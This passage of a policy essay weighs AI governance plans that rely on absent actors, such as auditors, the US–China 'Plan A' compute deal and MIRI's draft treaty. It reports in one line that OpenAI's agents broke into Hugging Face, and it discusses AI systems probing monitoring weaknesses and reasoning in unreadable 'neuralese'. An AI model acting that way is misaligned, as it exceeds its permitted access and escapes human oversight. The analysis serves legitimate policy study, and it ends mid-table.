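A legislature can delay a duty until there is capacity to support it, as Congress did when it gave accounting firms 180 days to register after the SEC had found the PCAOB ready. The condition has to measure whether there is enough capacity for all the work the duty creates. Suppose the FRONTIER Act's verification duty covers six developers. The bill requires a report on each at least every six months, which would take about 40 full-time staff at 40 person-months per report. But the first licensed verifier might have only ten, enough for three of the 12 reports due each year. All six developers would still have to hire a verifier a year after that first license. A better condition would be that licensed verifiers can together produce 12 reports of a stated depth each year.

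Somebody also has to judge whether the condition holds, and it should not be developers or verifiers, because both have an interest in the answer. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on the market for verifiers and their independence. Congress could ask for an estimate of verifiers' capacity in the same report.

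Phasing in an audit requirement reduces the number of auditors needed at the start. When the EU extended its medical device deadlines, it gave the riskiest products less time than the others. An AI law could likewise begin deep audits with the most capable models. Starting with smaller developers to gain experience would use scarce auditors where they could prevent the least harm.

Public money can pay for what customers will not, such as training, shared test methods and the office that approves auditors. It can come from compulsory fees instead of taxes. Public companies fund most of the PCAOB's budget this way, so the board doesn't rely on Congress for money each year. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit AI evaluators and fund them. This would help with the evaluators' independence as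 well as their supply, though someone would have to found the clearinghouse too.

Finally, the law can name a public body that must carry out an assessment when no private auditor is available. American states faced a similar problem when they required drivers to buy car insurance and some could not find a willing insurer. They set up assigned-risk plans, which distribute these drivers among the insurers operating in the state. For AI audits, CAISI could be the assessor of last resort and charge the developer for its work. It would need a permanent team, which would move part of the staffing problem to the government, but that team could be much smaller than one that audited every developer.

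### Whether waiting removes the pressure to build

A serious objection to delaying an audit requirement until there are enough auditors is that there may never be enough. Without the requirement, audit firms have no customers to train staff for. Developers that dislike audits would also have a reason to keep auditors scarce. They could postpone the requirement by hiring evaluators for their own safety teams, and meanwhile continue releasing models that no outsider had to check.

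Repeated postponements have a similar effect. Suppose an accounting firm would have to spend $6 million to build an AI audit team, which would earn $4 million a year for three years if the audit duty starts on time and nothing if it never starts. The investment breaks even if the firm sees a 50 percent chance that the legislature will keep to its date. A firm that has watched Europe delay its rules for both medical devices and AI might put the chance lower and decide not to invest. Companies that prepared early for those rules also spent money that their slower competitors could put off spending, so companies learn to wait.

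Supporters of fixed dates can point to Europe's notified bodies, whose number kept rising after the law created demand for them. They can also point to the AI Act. The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk duties once it decided that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Legislators chose to make those the fixed start dates instead, which lets companies and assessors plan.

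The objection is a reason not to wait indefinitely, but it does not show that a deadline alone is enough. The medical device law had a firm date and severe consequences for missing it, and certifiers still came too late. When a deadline passes with too few auditors, a legislature can postpone it, punish companies for lacking audits they cannot buy, or accept poor audits. Each option makes the next deadline less credible or the audits less useful.

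The EU's 2023 extension for medical devices suggests a better way to keep manufacturers under pressure to comply. They got the extra time only if they applied for certification by May 2024 and signed an agreement with a notified body by that September. Companies that did nothing lost their old certificates. The EU made allowance for the shortage of notified bodies but still held manufacturers to the step they controlled, which was applying.

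An AI law could do the same by fixing the date when audits become mandatory and letting their depth depend on auditing capacity. For instance, it could require developers to keep auditable records and pay into a fund for training auditors from the day it took effect. Full audits would begin once an independent office certified that capacity was sufficient, and no later than January 2029. If capacity was still short on that date, CAISI would assess the developers with the most capable models first and charge them for it, while the others underwent simpler audits. Developers would then gain very little by hiring auditors away, because government assessors would replace them. Firms that trained auditors early would know when their customers had to start paying.

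## What happens if the actor never arrives or breaks down

A fallback is what a plan prescribes if the actor it relies on is absent, late or unable to do its job. For example, a plan might have CAISI audit developers when private auditors are scarce. A planner should also ask what the plan would leave behind if its actor failed and no fallback worked.

The plan may still do some good. If a law makes developers keep auditable records and no auditor ever reads them, investigators can still use the records after an accident. It may instead do nothing. The verification duty in the FRONTIER Act, for instance, would never begin if the federal office licensed nobody. Or the plan may leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried it. Europe's medical device rules could have taken useful devices off the market if the deadline had not been extended.

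A failed plan should be compared with a world in which nobody tried it. AI may be more dangerous when an agreement to slow it collapses than when governments signed the agreement, but AI would have advanced without the agreement too. The comparison should also include what the attempt used up, such as public support, since voters who supported one failed pause may not support another.

The timing of the failure also matters. An actor that never arrives usually leaves things much as they were, whereas one that breaks down after ten years may already have changed who holds the money, the technology or the weapons.

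### Equal chances of success, unequal failures

Suppose having no plan is worth 0. If a plan succeeds with probability p, its success is worth S and its failure is worth F, then:

Expected value = p × S + (1 − p) × F

Suppose two plans each have a 40 percent chance of success, and success is worth 100. If the first fails, it leaves behind useful records worth 10, so its expected value is 46. If the second fails, it does damage worth −50, so its expected value is only 10. The first plan is better than no plan whatever its chance of success, but the second is better only if its chance is above one in three.

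Much of the difference depends on reversibility, which is how fully and how easily people can undo a plan's steps if it fails. A legislature can repeal a law and an army can destroy a data center, but nobody can make a published algorithm secret again. Undoing a step also requires an actor willing to do it. If the plan doesn't identify that actor, its reversibility depends on another assumed actor.

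### The deal in Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a good test because reversibility is part of its design. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published the scenario in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until 2040. In its announcement, the project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, and says that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the United States and China.

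The authors mainly fear an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and progress speeds up out of control. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the proposed remedy. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them to data centers that each side's auditors could inspect. They would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s with systems about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems would spend years working out how to make more powerful AI safe.

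During the deal, companies would have to publish their new algorithms, and a body called the Consortium would decide which ones were too dangerous to use. Progress would come mainly from adding computing power. The Consortium is an assumed actor in important respects. A LessWrong post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan describes monitoring and mutual destruction in detail but gives no decision procedures.

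*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists reversibility among the plan's four principles. If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the computing power built since it began. To make this possible, the United States would put almost all its data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the other side. The authors call the arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction".

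Each side would also keep some chips in "cold storage", in proportions matching the balance before the deal. If the deal broke down, both would in theory return to roughly that balance.

### Forethought's objection

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the deal could make a later intelligence explosion much faster. It compares the accumulated chips to dry tinder stacked inside a city with a fire at the gates.

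Its calculation uses the plan's own figures. Total computing power grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033, and about a hundredfold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so an explosion would be about 25 (5²) times faster in 2033 than in 2030, and roughly 600 (5⁴) times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

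The 2040 figure depends heavily on its inputs. The plan gives a range for the growth of computing power after 2034, and Forethought uses the middle. The low end gives a speed-up of about 240 and the high end about 1,600, so the year would shrink to between 5 and 37 hours. Even 37 hours would leave governments almost no time to respond. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, though, so the fivefold rule is a guess, extended over a very wide range.

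Unused algorithms would add to the danger, because a country that broke the deal could immediately use every published technique that the Consortium had banned. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to do so, which would give each of them a reason to act before the others.

The harm occurs only if the deal starts and then fails. If Washington and Beijing never sign, nobody builds the extra data centers and Plan A has no effect. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that such a deal has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If that risk is the same each year, there is about a 19 percent chance that the deal fails in the first three years and a 31 percent chance that it fails in the next seven. Roughly three in five failures would therefore come after the third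 year, when computing power had already grown a hundredfold.

### Whether either side would destroy the data centers

The plan would counter this danger by destroying the chips, but Forethought gives reasons to doubt that anyone would do so in time. Detection might take days, which is too slow if an intelligence explosion takes hours. A country that cheated could have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the monitoring.

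Destruction might also be slow. The cheating country could fly in troops to defend its data centers or secretly disable the shutdown mechanism. A third power makes destruction harder. If Europe caught up and put some data centers near China, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them.

Forethought worries most about whether countries would be willing to attack. The threat of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would also discourage China from destroying American data centers, because the United States would then destroy China's. To prevent rapid rebuilding, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robot industry, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destroying whole industries.

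Cold storage weakens China's incentive further. In the plan's 2040 scenario, China has 20 percent of the world's computing power and the United States has 35 percent. In cold storage, the shares are 8 and 80 percent. If China punished American cheating, it would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much. The co-author presents the return to the old balance as fair, which it is compared with 2030, but a Chinese leader deciding in 2040 would compare it with the 2040 shares.

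Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. That would remove hesitation, but the plan would then depend on systems that nobody has built, and a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. If the chance of a false alarm were 1 percent each year, the chance of at least one over a decade would be almost 10 percent.

### The alternative and the authors' answers

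Forethought would rather begin by banning new data centers and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. Much less computing power would then build up, so a breakdown would be less explosive.

The alternative has safety drawbacks. Developers with plenty of computing power can use large models that write out their reasoning in readable words, but developers with less would probably turn to smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read. Software also leaks more easily than hardware, so secret projects would benefit from progress made elsewhere.

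Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but argues that starting with software keeps more options open. Governments can add chips later if needed, but would find it very hard to give up data centers and factories that had become valuable. This argument is strong for hardware but weaker for software, because people can't unlearn an algorithm the way they can destroy a chip.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* concedes that if the deal broke down, having built more computing power could "easily lead to more risk" than no slowdown, which is why the plan needs a way to destroy that computing power. The post still prefers advances in hardware to advances in algorithms, because inspectors can count and guard chips while algorithms leak. It also argues that extra chips let developers use safer but less efficient methods.

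The co-author also defends the choice of Mongolia and Canada. If the data centers were far from the rival, one side might defend them successfully, the two might fight over them, or neither might bother to destroy them. If they are close to the rival, the owner can't expect to hold them, so it has a reason to destroy them itself as it leaves. This is a good answer to Forethought's worry about troops, but it doesn't address the case where a side detects cheating and then hesitates.

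The authors are not committed to a single design. One of them wrote in the comments on the announcement that Plan S, a much longer halt to AI development, "might even be better than Plan A".

How much Forethought's objection matters depends largely on how dangerous the world would be without the plan. The co-author puts the chance of a "great future" at 95 percent if countries carry out Plan A well for ten years, and 20 percent with no slowdown. If the plan had a 50 percent chance of breaking down, and every breakdown ended in disaster, the chance of a great future would still be about 48 percent (0.5 × 0.95). The co-author also sees a 20 percent risk that a secret project overtakes the deal. If that lowered the plan's chance of success from 50 to 30 percent, and also always ended in disaster, the chance of a great future would be about 29 percent, still higher than the 20 percent with no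 slowdown.

The answer is different for an optimist who puts the chance of a great future at 90 percent without any slowdown. Suppose Plan A has a 50 percent chance of breaking down and is certain to bring a great future if it holds together. The chance of a great future after a breakdown would still have to be above 80 percent for the plan to be worthwhile (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9). A chance that high is hard to believe with an explosion lasting less than a day. Forethought agrees that dry tinder matters little to someone who already expects catastrophe, and says it is sympathetic to Plan A overall.

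### A halt with a new authority

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²², and restricts research that would make AI more capable. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

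The draft describes its new authority in much more detail than the published discussion of Plan A describes the Consortium. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy and pay for the system. A Coalition Technical Body under a director-general would track chips, monitor how people use them, keep a list of permitted training methods and define prohibited research. The draft sets no start date and concedes that the political will for the system does not yet exist.

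The new authority would share the checking with the United States and China, which would each run an independent verification effort with their own satellites and intelligence services. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it received. If it became slow or incompetent, each government could still watch the other, but they would lose continuous monitoring inside declared data centers and an agreed list of what is allowed.

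The draft treaty is weak on suspected secret sites because inspecting one requires consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The remaining option would be "Protective Actions", which any party could take if it had credible evidence of a serious violation. These range up to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centers, as a last resort. This fallback uses actors that already exist, but between two nuclear powers it could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

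A deadlocked council would also weaken the treaty gradually. The director-general could tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If the research restrictions failed and that trend continued, in five years a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today, which is above the 10²⁶ threshold in the American laws and bills on frontier models.

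| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody signs | AI develops as it would have | The same, plus whatever the early steps achieved |
| If it breaks down after years | Far more chips and a stock of unused algorithms | Monitored chips still exist, but researchers have developed fewer new algorithms |
| How the parties limit the damage | Each side disables the other's data centers | A country that withdraws gives up its large chip clusters; others may use force |
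| Who might refuse | A government that would lose most of its industry | The withdrawing government, or rivals afraid of war |

The draft treaty requires a country to give 12 months' notice before it leaves and to hand over or disable its chips in that time. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, including kill switches like those in Plan A, but leave them out of the main text. They also let existing chips stay in use, which makes the treaty easier to accept but shortens "breakout time", the time a country would need to build superintelligence after deciding to cheat. They estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments dismantled the chips and the supply chain instead.

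A partial version would still do some good. Scher and colleagues sketch a staged path that starts with steps needing little trust, such as a joint declaration, research on verification and secure lines between officials. Starting this way reduces the circularity problem. If progress stopped there, the two governments would still know more about where chips are and could talk in an emergency. They estimate that a deal between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up.

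### Company promises that depend on rivals

AI companies also make promises that depend on other actors. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of increasingly capable models. The original 2023 version committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

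Anthropic can keep some of its new promises without relying on anyone else. It will publish Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and how well its safeguards address them. It will also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public targets rather than binding commitments. TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (February 2026) reported that the company also promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It will delay development if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

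The policy also recommends stronger safeguards for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to adopt all of these alone, so full adoption depends on rivals agreeing to them or governments requiring them. If neither happens, the reports and the company's own safeguards remain, but Anthropic does not promise to pause in a close race.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. Scher and colleagues lend this some support, estimating that if the entire United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If only one American company paused, its rivals would presumably catch up sooner.

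Critics object that the commitment now disappears when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. Transformer, an AI policy publication, headlined its February 2026 analysis *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The change was less abrupt than it seems, because earlier versions of the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same danger threshold without those safeguards.

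The disagreement is partly about how rivals would respond to a pause, which nobody knows. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, so the total risk is about 9.6 percent. If one pauses and the others don't change, the total falls to about 7.8 percent, so the pause helps even though it doesn't stop the race. But if the pause raises each rival's risk above about 2.5 percent, for example because rivals learn less from the careful company's research, the total risk rises.

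A conditional promise can still be useful if rivals know exactly what would bring it into effect. Two companies that each promise to pause "if the other does" can both keep their word and never pause. To avoid this, each could name the rivals, the safeguards all of them must adopt, a common start date and an outside body to confirm that everyone has complied. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so those two companies could begin without waiting for a new institution, though METR would need broader access at OpenAI than it has now.

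## Whether a plan with a missing actor is still worth proposing

Even when a good fallback would limit the harm if a plan's actor never arrives, people disagree about whether the plan is worth proposing. Critics object that its proposers are comparing the present with an institution that exists only on paper, and that the plan takes effort from what people could do now and gives them a reason to wait. Defenders reply that every plan relies on somebody, and that governments may turn to an unlikely plan in a crisis.

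### The nirvana objection

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticized a common argument for government action. Kenneth Arrow had argued that private firms would spend too little on research, because others can benefit from an invention without paying its full value, and that the government or another nonprofit body should fund more research. Demsetz replied that this showed only that markets fall short of an ideal, and that Arrow still had to show that a real government would do better. He called comparing an ideal with an imperfect reality the "nirvana" approach, and wanted economists to compare real institutions with one another.

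Harold Demsetz described three errors people make when they compare existing institutions with ideal ones, and advocates of AI auditors can make all three. They may assume that outsiders will do well just because developers do badly. They may ignore what would be lost, such as the safety research that experts give up when they become auditors. They may also expect auditors to lack ordinary motives, such as the wish to be hired again.

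Auditors should be judged by the staff and access that the law would probably give them. The same caution applies to Plan A, the proposed US–Chinese deal to delay superintelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten, it was published partly to set a "floor", so that when a politician proposes a data center ban or a job retraining program, readers ask whether it leads anywhere as good as Plan A. But Lawfare reports that in August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group behind the plan, gave it only an 18 percent chance. Other proposals should therefore be compared with an 18 percent chance of Plan A and an 82 percent chance of whatever happens without it.

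People who prefer no plan can also make Demsetz's mistake by idealizing the present. Those who favor doing nothing are assuming that companies' safeguards will hold and that governments will react in time. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that anyone who expects to "muddle through" should also work out, step by step, what that would look like.

### Effort taken from the present

One objection to Plan A is that it lets people wait. In its scenario, almost nothing important happens until the United States and China reach a deal. Before then, Congress passes only modest reforms, such as a transparency law. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this may have been a mistake. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, because it may be easier to achieve and because China is more likely to agree to something America already does. Some American officials argue the reverse, that they can't act until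 China does, and a plan that begins with a foreign government's consent makes that easier to argue.

Distant plans also compete with present work for money and staff. The choice between them should depend on how much the extra effort would change, not just on the odds of success. If an inspectorate would be worth 100 and a campaign would raise its chance from 2 to 4 percent, the campaign adds 2 in expected value. The same money might raise the chance of a whistleblower law worth 10 from 40 to 70 percent, which adds 3. But if the law already had many backers, the money might raise its chance only to 50 percent. That would add 1, so the inspectorate would be the better choice despite its low odds.

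*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to AI. Plan 1 is to stop the race to superintelligence by international agreement, and Plan 2 is to make superintelligence safe while the race continues. The post argues that Plan 2 already gets far more money, so even people who have more hope in Plan 2 might do more good by supporting Plan 1. It gives no figures, so its conclusion depends on the author's impression of the funding. One comment points out that the plans can also work against each other, because someone who wants the most careful company to win has a reason to speed it up, which makes the race harder to stop.

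### Leicht's case against building institutions in advance

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht directs both objections at proposals to set up treaties and international bodies before very powerful AI arrives. He thinks many advocates mistake the task for a coordination problem, in which governments only need to find an arrangement that suits them all. He believes no such arrangement exists. He explains the two major powers' reluctance much as Chatham House does, and adds that smaller powers have no leverage over them.

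Leicht's argument about timing does not depend on who governs in Washington or Beijing. Governments will change their minds about AI several times while they negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law on a minor subject. Once AI became politically prominent, ministers and heads of government took over from technical officials, reopened the officials' compromises, and nearly abandoned the Act. Governments also start from very different views of what is at stake. An American framework sorted countries into three tiers by how many advanced chips they could import, and neither India nor the EU fought hard over its placement. Leicht concludes that their diplomats did not understand how much AI mattered.

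He therefore expects international agreements to be narrow and to follow crises. In 1922 the naval powers agreed to limit their fleets only after Britain could no longer afford the arms race and America had little need for more ships. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in a deal that the United States, China and Russia supported, but it did not last.

The Iranian case also supports part of what Leicht opposes. To check that Iran was complying, governments relied on the IAEA, which they had founded almost sixty years earlier. Without it, the negotiators would have needed to create an inspectorate, which usually takes years. The naval treaty could do without one because battleships are hard to hide. AI training is much easier to hide, so a crisis agreement on AI would probably need an inspectorate that already existed.

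Leicht does want people to prepare. He recommends keeping short proposals "in the drawer", written so that leaders can adopt one part and ignore the rest. He also recommends informing officials in countries that might mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar. He warns that the Treaty of Versailles went badly partly because its negotiators sidelined the experts. But his alternative also has missing actors, because someone has to write the proposals, keep them current and have enough standing that leaders would call them in a crisis.

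### Ideas ready for a crisis

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives the best-known account of why preparing a proposal in advance might work. In his account, problems gain and lose public attention, specialists develop proposals, and elections and shifts in public mood change the politics, all largely independently. A "policy window" opens when a problem, a proposal and a favorable political moment come together. It usually closes soon, so people who have yet to write their proposal tend to miss it.

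Milton Friedman made a similar point in 1982, when he wrote that what governments do in a crisis depends on the ideas "lying around". For example, he argued for floating exchange rates in an essay published in 1953, and the major economies adopted them twenty years later, when the system of fixed rates collapsed. That change needed no new institution, because governments mainly had to stop defending fixed prices for their currencies. By contrast, an inspectorate that exists only as a design would still have to recruit inspectors after the crisis began.

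The odds can change quickly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Kokotajlo raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and cut his estimate that the race would continue at full speed from 30 to 20 percent. He also told Lawfare that about a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking for governments to be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

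But a ready design does not guarantee that anyone will use it. The White House accord left its auditors undefined, although Brundage and colleagues had published detailed audit levels eight months earlier. *The bottleneck is political will not research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that good policy ideas are no longer scarce, and that governments do not use them because most influential policymakers do not believe the problem exists. The accord fits that explanation, though the signatories may instead have known about stricter definitions and not wanted them. In either case, another design would have helped less than an advocate with access to the accord's drafters.

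### Recommendations, forecasts and pessimism

Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to "recommend what would actually be good" to an audience that will probably not listen. That is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses the plan as a bad prediction, since a person can recommend something without predicting that it will happen, as a doctor may when telling a patient to stop smoking.

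Someone deciding whether to spend five years working on the plan needs a prediction, which is hard to extract from a story that mixes hope with realism. Zvi (2026) reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who helped improve Plan A, criticized it because readers could not easily tell which events the authors wanted and which they had included to make the story believable. One of the authors pointed him to a supplement that separates them, but planners would do better to mark the difference in the plan itself.

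Zvi answers the objection that America or China "would never do it" with "Not with that attitude." The joke has a serious point, because pessimism can fulfill itself. Suppose two states are considering a joint inspectorate. Each gains 10 if both join, loses 5 if it joins alone, and gets 0 if it stays out. Joining is worthwhile for a state that thinks the other is more than one-third likely to join. If each puts the chance at 20 percent, both stay out, and each takes the other's absence as proof that it was right. With the same payoffs, both would join if each put the chance at 50 percent.

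The argument fails if a state would lose 5 even when both join, for instance because inspectors would see its military secrets. Even complete confidence in the other side would not then persuade it to join. Leicht and Zvi therefore disagree largely about why governments hold back. Pessimism is part of the problem if governments distrust each other, but it is accurate if joining is against their interests.

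The campaign group ControlAI offers some evidence from national politics. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) writes that others advised the group to campaign on "current issues" instead of extinction risk. It ignored them and briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and 112 lawmakers backed its campaign, which includes binding regulation. ControlAI is reporting its own success, and backing a campaign is politically far easier for a lawmaker than voting for a law that companies oppose. Still, if the group had taken the advice, it would not have learned that those lawmakers were willing to back its campaign.

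A proposal can also spread the pessimism it has to overcome. Ngo argued that Plan A discusses a race with China so much that it reinforces the idea, even though nobody wins a race that ends in losing control of AI. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo might be right, but that policymakers already think in terms of a race and he wanted to start from their concerns.

### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have long disputed whether to recommend the best available course of action or the best one given what people will in fact do. The standard example comes from *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never finish, even though he could.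 If he declines, a less qualified reviewer will deliver on time.

Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting and then writing is the best thing he can do, while actualists say he should decline. Louise defines possibilism as ranking options by their best possible outcomes, and actualism as ranking them by the outcomes that would actually follow.

Actualism implies that Procrastinate should decline, but also that he should accept and write the review. He cannot do both, so his obligations seem impossible to meet. In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter reply that he should decline only because he would not write the review if he accepted. If he did accept and write it, that reason would disappear, and he would have done everything he should.

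Both views have an awkward consequence. Possibilism implies that Procrastinate should accept, even though accepting leads to the worst result. On actualism, his own laziness excuses him, and an AI company could use the same reasoning to argue that it should not promise to pause because it would break the promise. An adviser can avoid part of the dispute, since even someone who thinks Procrastinate has a duty to accept can advise the editor to ask someone else.

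The example also shows how much a plan may assume. The dispute is about a person's own later choices, and both sides treat other people's behavior as a fact about the situation. Someone advising Congress can therefore appeal to possibilism to set aside the likelihood that Congress will lose interest, but not the likelihood that China will refuse. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A simply assumes the government does what the plan recommends. That is a reasonable way to advise Washington, but Plan A needs separate reasons to think that Beijing would sign.

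PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes cases in which doing a thing well is best, not doing it is second best, doing it badly is worst, and the person would in fact do it badly. An audit law can fit this description. Suppose an audit duty is worth 100 with proper funding and −20 without it, because weak audits give false assurance. A modest law that makes developers keep records and has CAISI's existing staff check a few of them is worth 30. A possibilist recommends the audit duty, while an actualist who is sure that Congress will not fund it recommends the modest law.

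Usually nobody is sure whether the missing actor will do its part. *Probabilism* defends a third position, in which a person's future choices are still open. In practice, an adviser can weigh the outcomes by their chances. Suppose an audit duty is worth 100 if Congress funds the audits and −20 if it doesn't, while a more modest law is worth 30 either way. If the chance of funding is 30 percent, the duty has an expected value of 16 (0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20), so the modest law is better. The audit duty is better only if the chance of funding exceeds about 42 percent.

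Congress could also rule out the worst outcome by passing the modest law now and having the audit duty replace it only when the money is in place. With the same 30 percent chance of funding, this combined law is worth 51 (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 30), more than either alternative. Procrastinate could do much the same by agreeing that the other reviewer takes over if he has sent nothing by a fixed date.

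### The AI safety plan of 2024

A plan that relies mainly on existing actors can have the same problem. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series on LessWrong, describes a plan for AI safety as its author understood it in mid-2024. People who worried about catastrophic risk would first buy time, mainly by getting AI companies to promise to pause if tests showed their models were too dangerous. They would then use AI systems that were powerful, but not too powerful, to make research perhaps two or three times faster. Finally, they would turn that research into technical and policy solutions for superintelligence.

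The plan was hardly utopian, since it treated an immediate halt to AI development as infeasible. But it assumed that companies would keep expensive promises while their rivals raced ahead, and it assigned no one to carry out the last step. The author recalls that this step got the least effort and that many people hoped to "wing it".

According to *Have we already lost?*, the people behind the plan largely did their part, but others did not. The plan's backers invested heavily in Anthropic, in tests of dangerous capabilities and in safety techniques for current models. Most companies adopted looser policies than Anthropic's, and then Anthropic loosened its own. The US administration also opposed or revoked many measures that the author had counted as progress, and AI advanced quickly enough to make nearly full automation of coding by 2028 a real possibility. The author helped write the blog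 post that first set out the vision for these company policies and now calls that earlier outlook naive.

*Have we already lost?* nevertheless concludes that the cause is not lost. It notes that the American public distrusts AI, that government testing institutes have survived, and that improvised safety techniques have worked on more capable models than some people expected. It dates from the spring, and the later attack on Hugging Face weakens the last point.

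One commenter said that the series covered only the plan of Constellation, a center in Berkeley that hosts many AI safety researchers, and that other groups had deliberately maintained different plans. The same commenter objected to counting the future as lost once it was outside the AI safety community's control, since other actors might still steer it. The series suggests that European governments might now be willing to oppose the US government. Another commenter doubted that those governments could slow an American developer, but pointed out that the Netherlands could refuse to supply the equipment that Taiwan uses to make chips.

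The author also claimed that the AI safety community has no real independent existence outside Anthropic. One reader called this an exaggeration, and another found a version of it plausible for technical work but false for governance and policy. When the author called the administration stupid and corrupt, a commenter replied that insults make national coordination harder because people who feel despised will not cooperate. If that is right, advocates can drive away an actor that their plan needs.

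The plan's supporters would have benefited from asking, as the actualist does, what a company would do once keeping its promise went against its interests. Their experience gives less support to the idea that planners should rely only on existing actors, because the companies already existed and were able to pause. The plan had assumed that they would also be willing to.

### When to propose the plan

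The critics are right to object when a plan asks people to wait for an actor whose absence benefits someone. If a government stays out of an inspectorate to protect its military secrets, a better charter will not persuade it to join. Legislators who postpone domestic rules until it joins give up a real benefit for an unlikely one. The critics are also right when a partly implemented plan would do harm, as when Congress passes an audit requirement but never funds it.

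Defenders of proposing such a plan have the better case when people hold back because of distrust or inattention, and when the early steps are useful even if the rest never follows. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research considers Plan A unlikely, but Zvi quotes him as saying that weaker versions would still be good because verification and transparency provide much of the plan's value. This argument is convincing for a version that stops at sharing information, but less so for one that collapses after ten years of building data centers, because the collapse could leave the world in more danger than before.

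Many plans combine steps that are useful without the missing actor and steps that depend on it, so proponents can recommend the first kind now and hold back the second. Proponents of an AI inspectorate could ask Congress to fund inspection research and train inspectors this year, since CAISI could employ the inspectors if no treaty followed. They could also propose domestic safety rules without waiting for other governments to sign. They would keep the full treaty as a finished draft, with a named person responsible for updating it and taking it to officials when a crisis made them willing to read it.

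## A full assessment of one plan: California's licensed verifiers

An assessor can combine the earlier questions into one procedure for deciding which parts of a plan can start now and which have to wait. California's plan is a good one to try it on, because the state has enacted part of it and is about to debate the rest. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the private organizations that check AI systems. In November his administration recommended making such checks compulsory for the largest developers and giving the state power to shut down dangerous models.

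### Nine questions in order

| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
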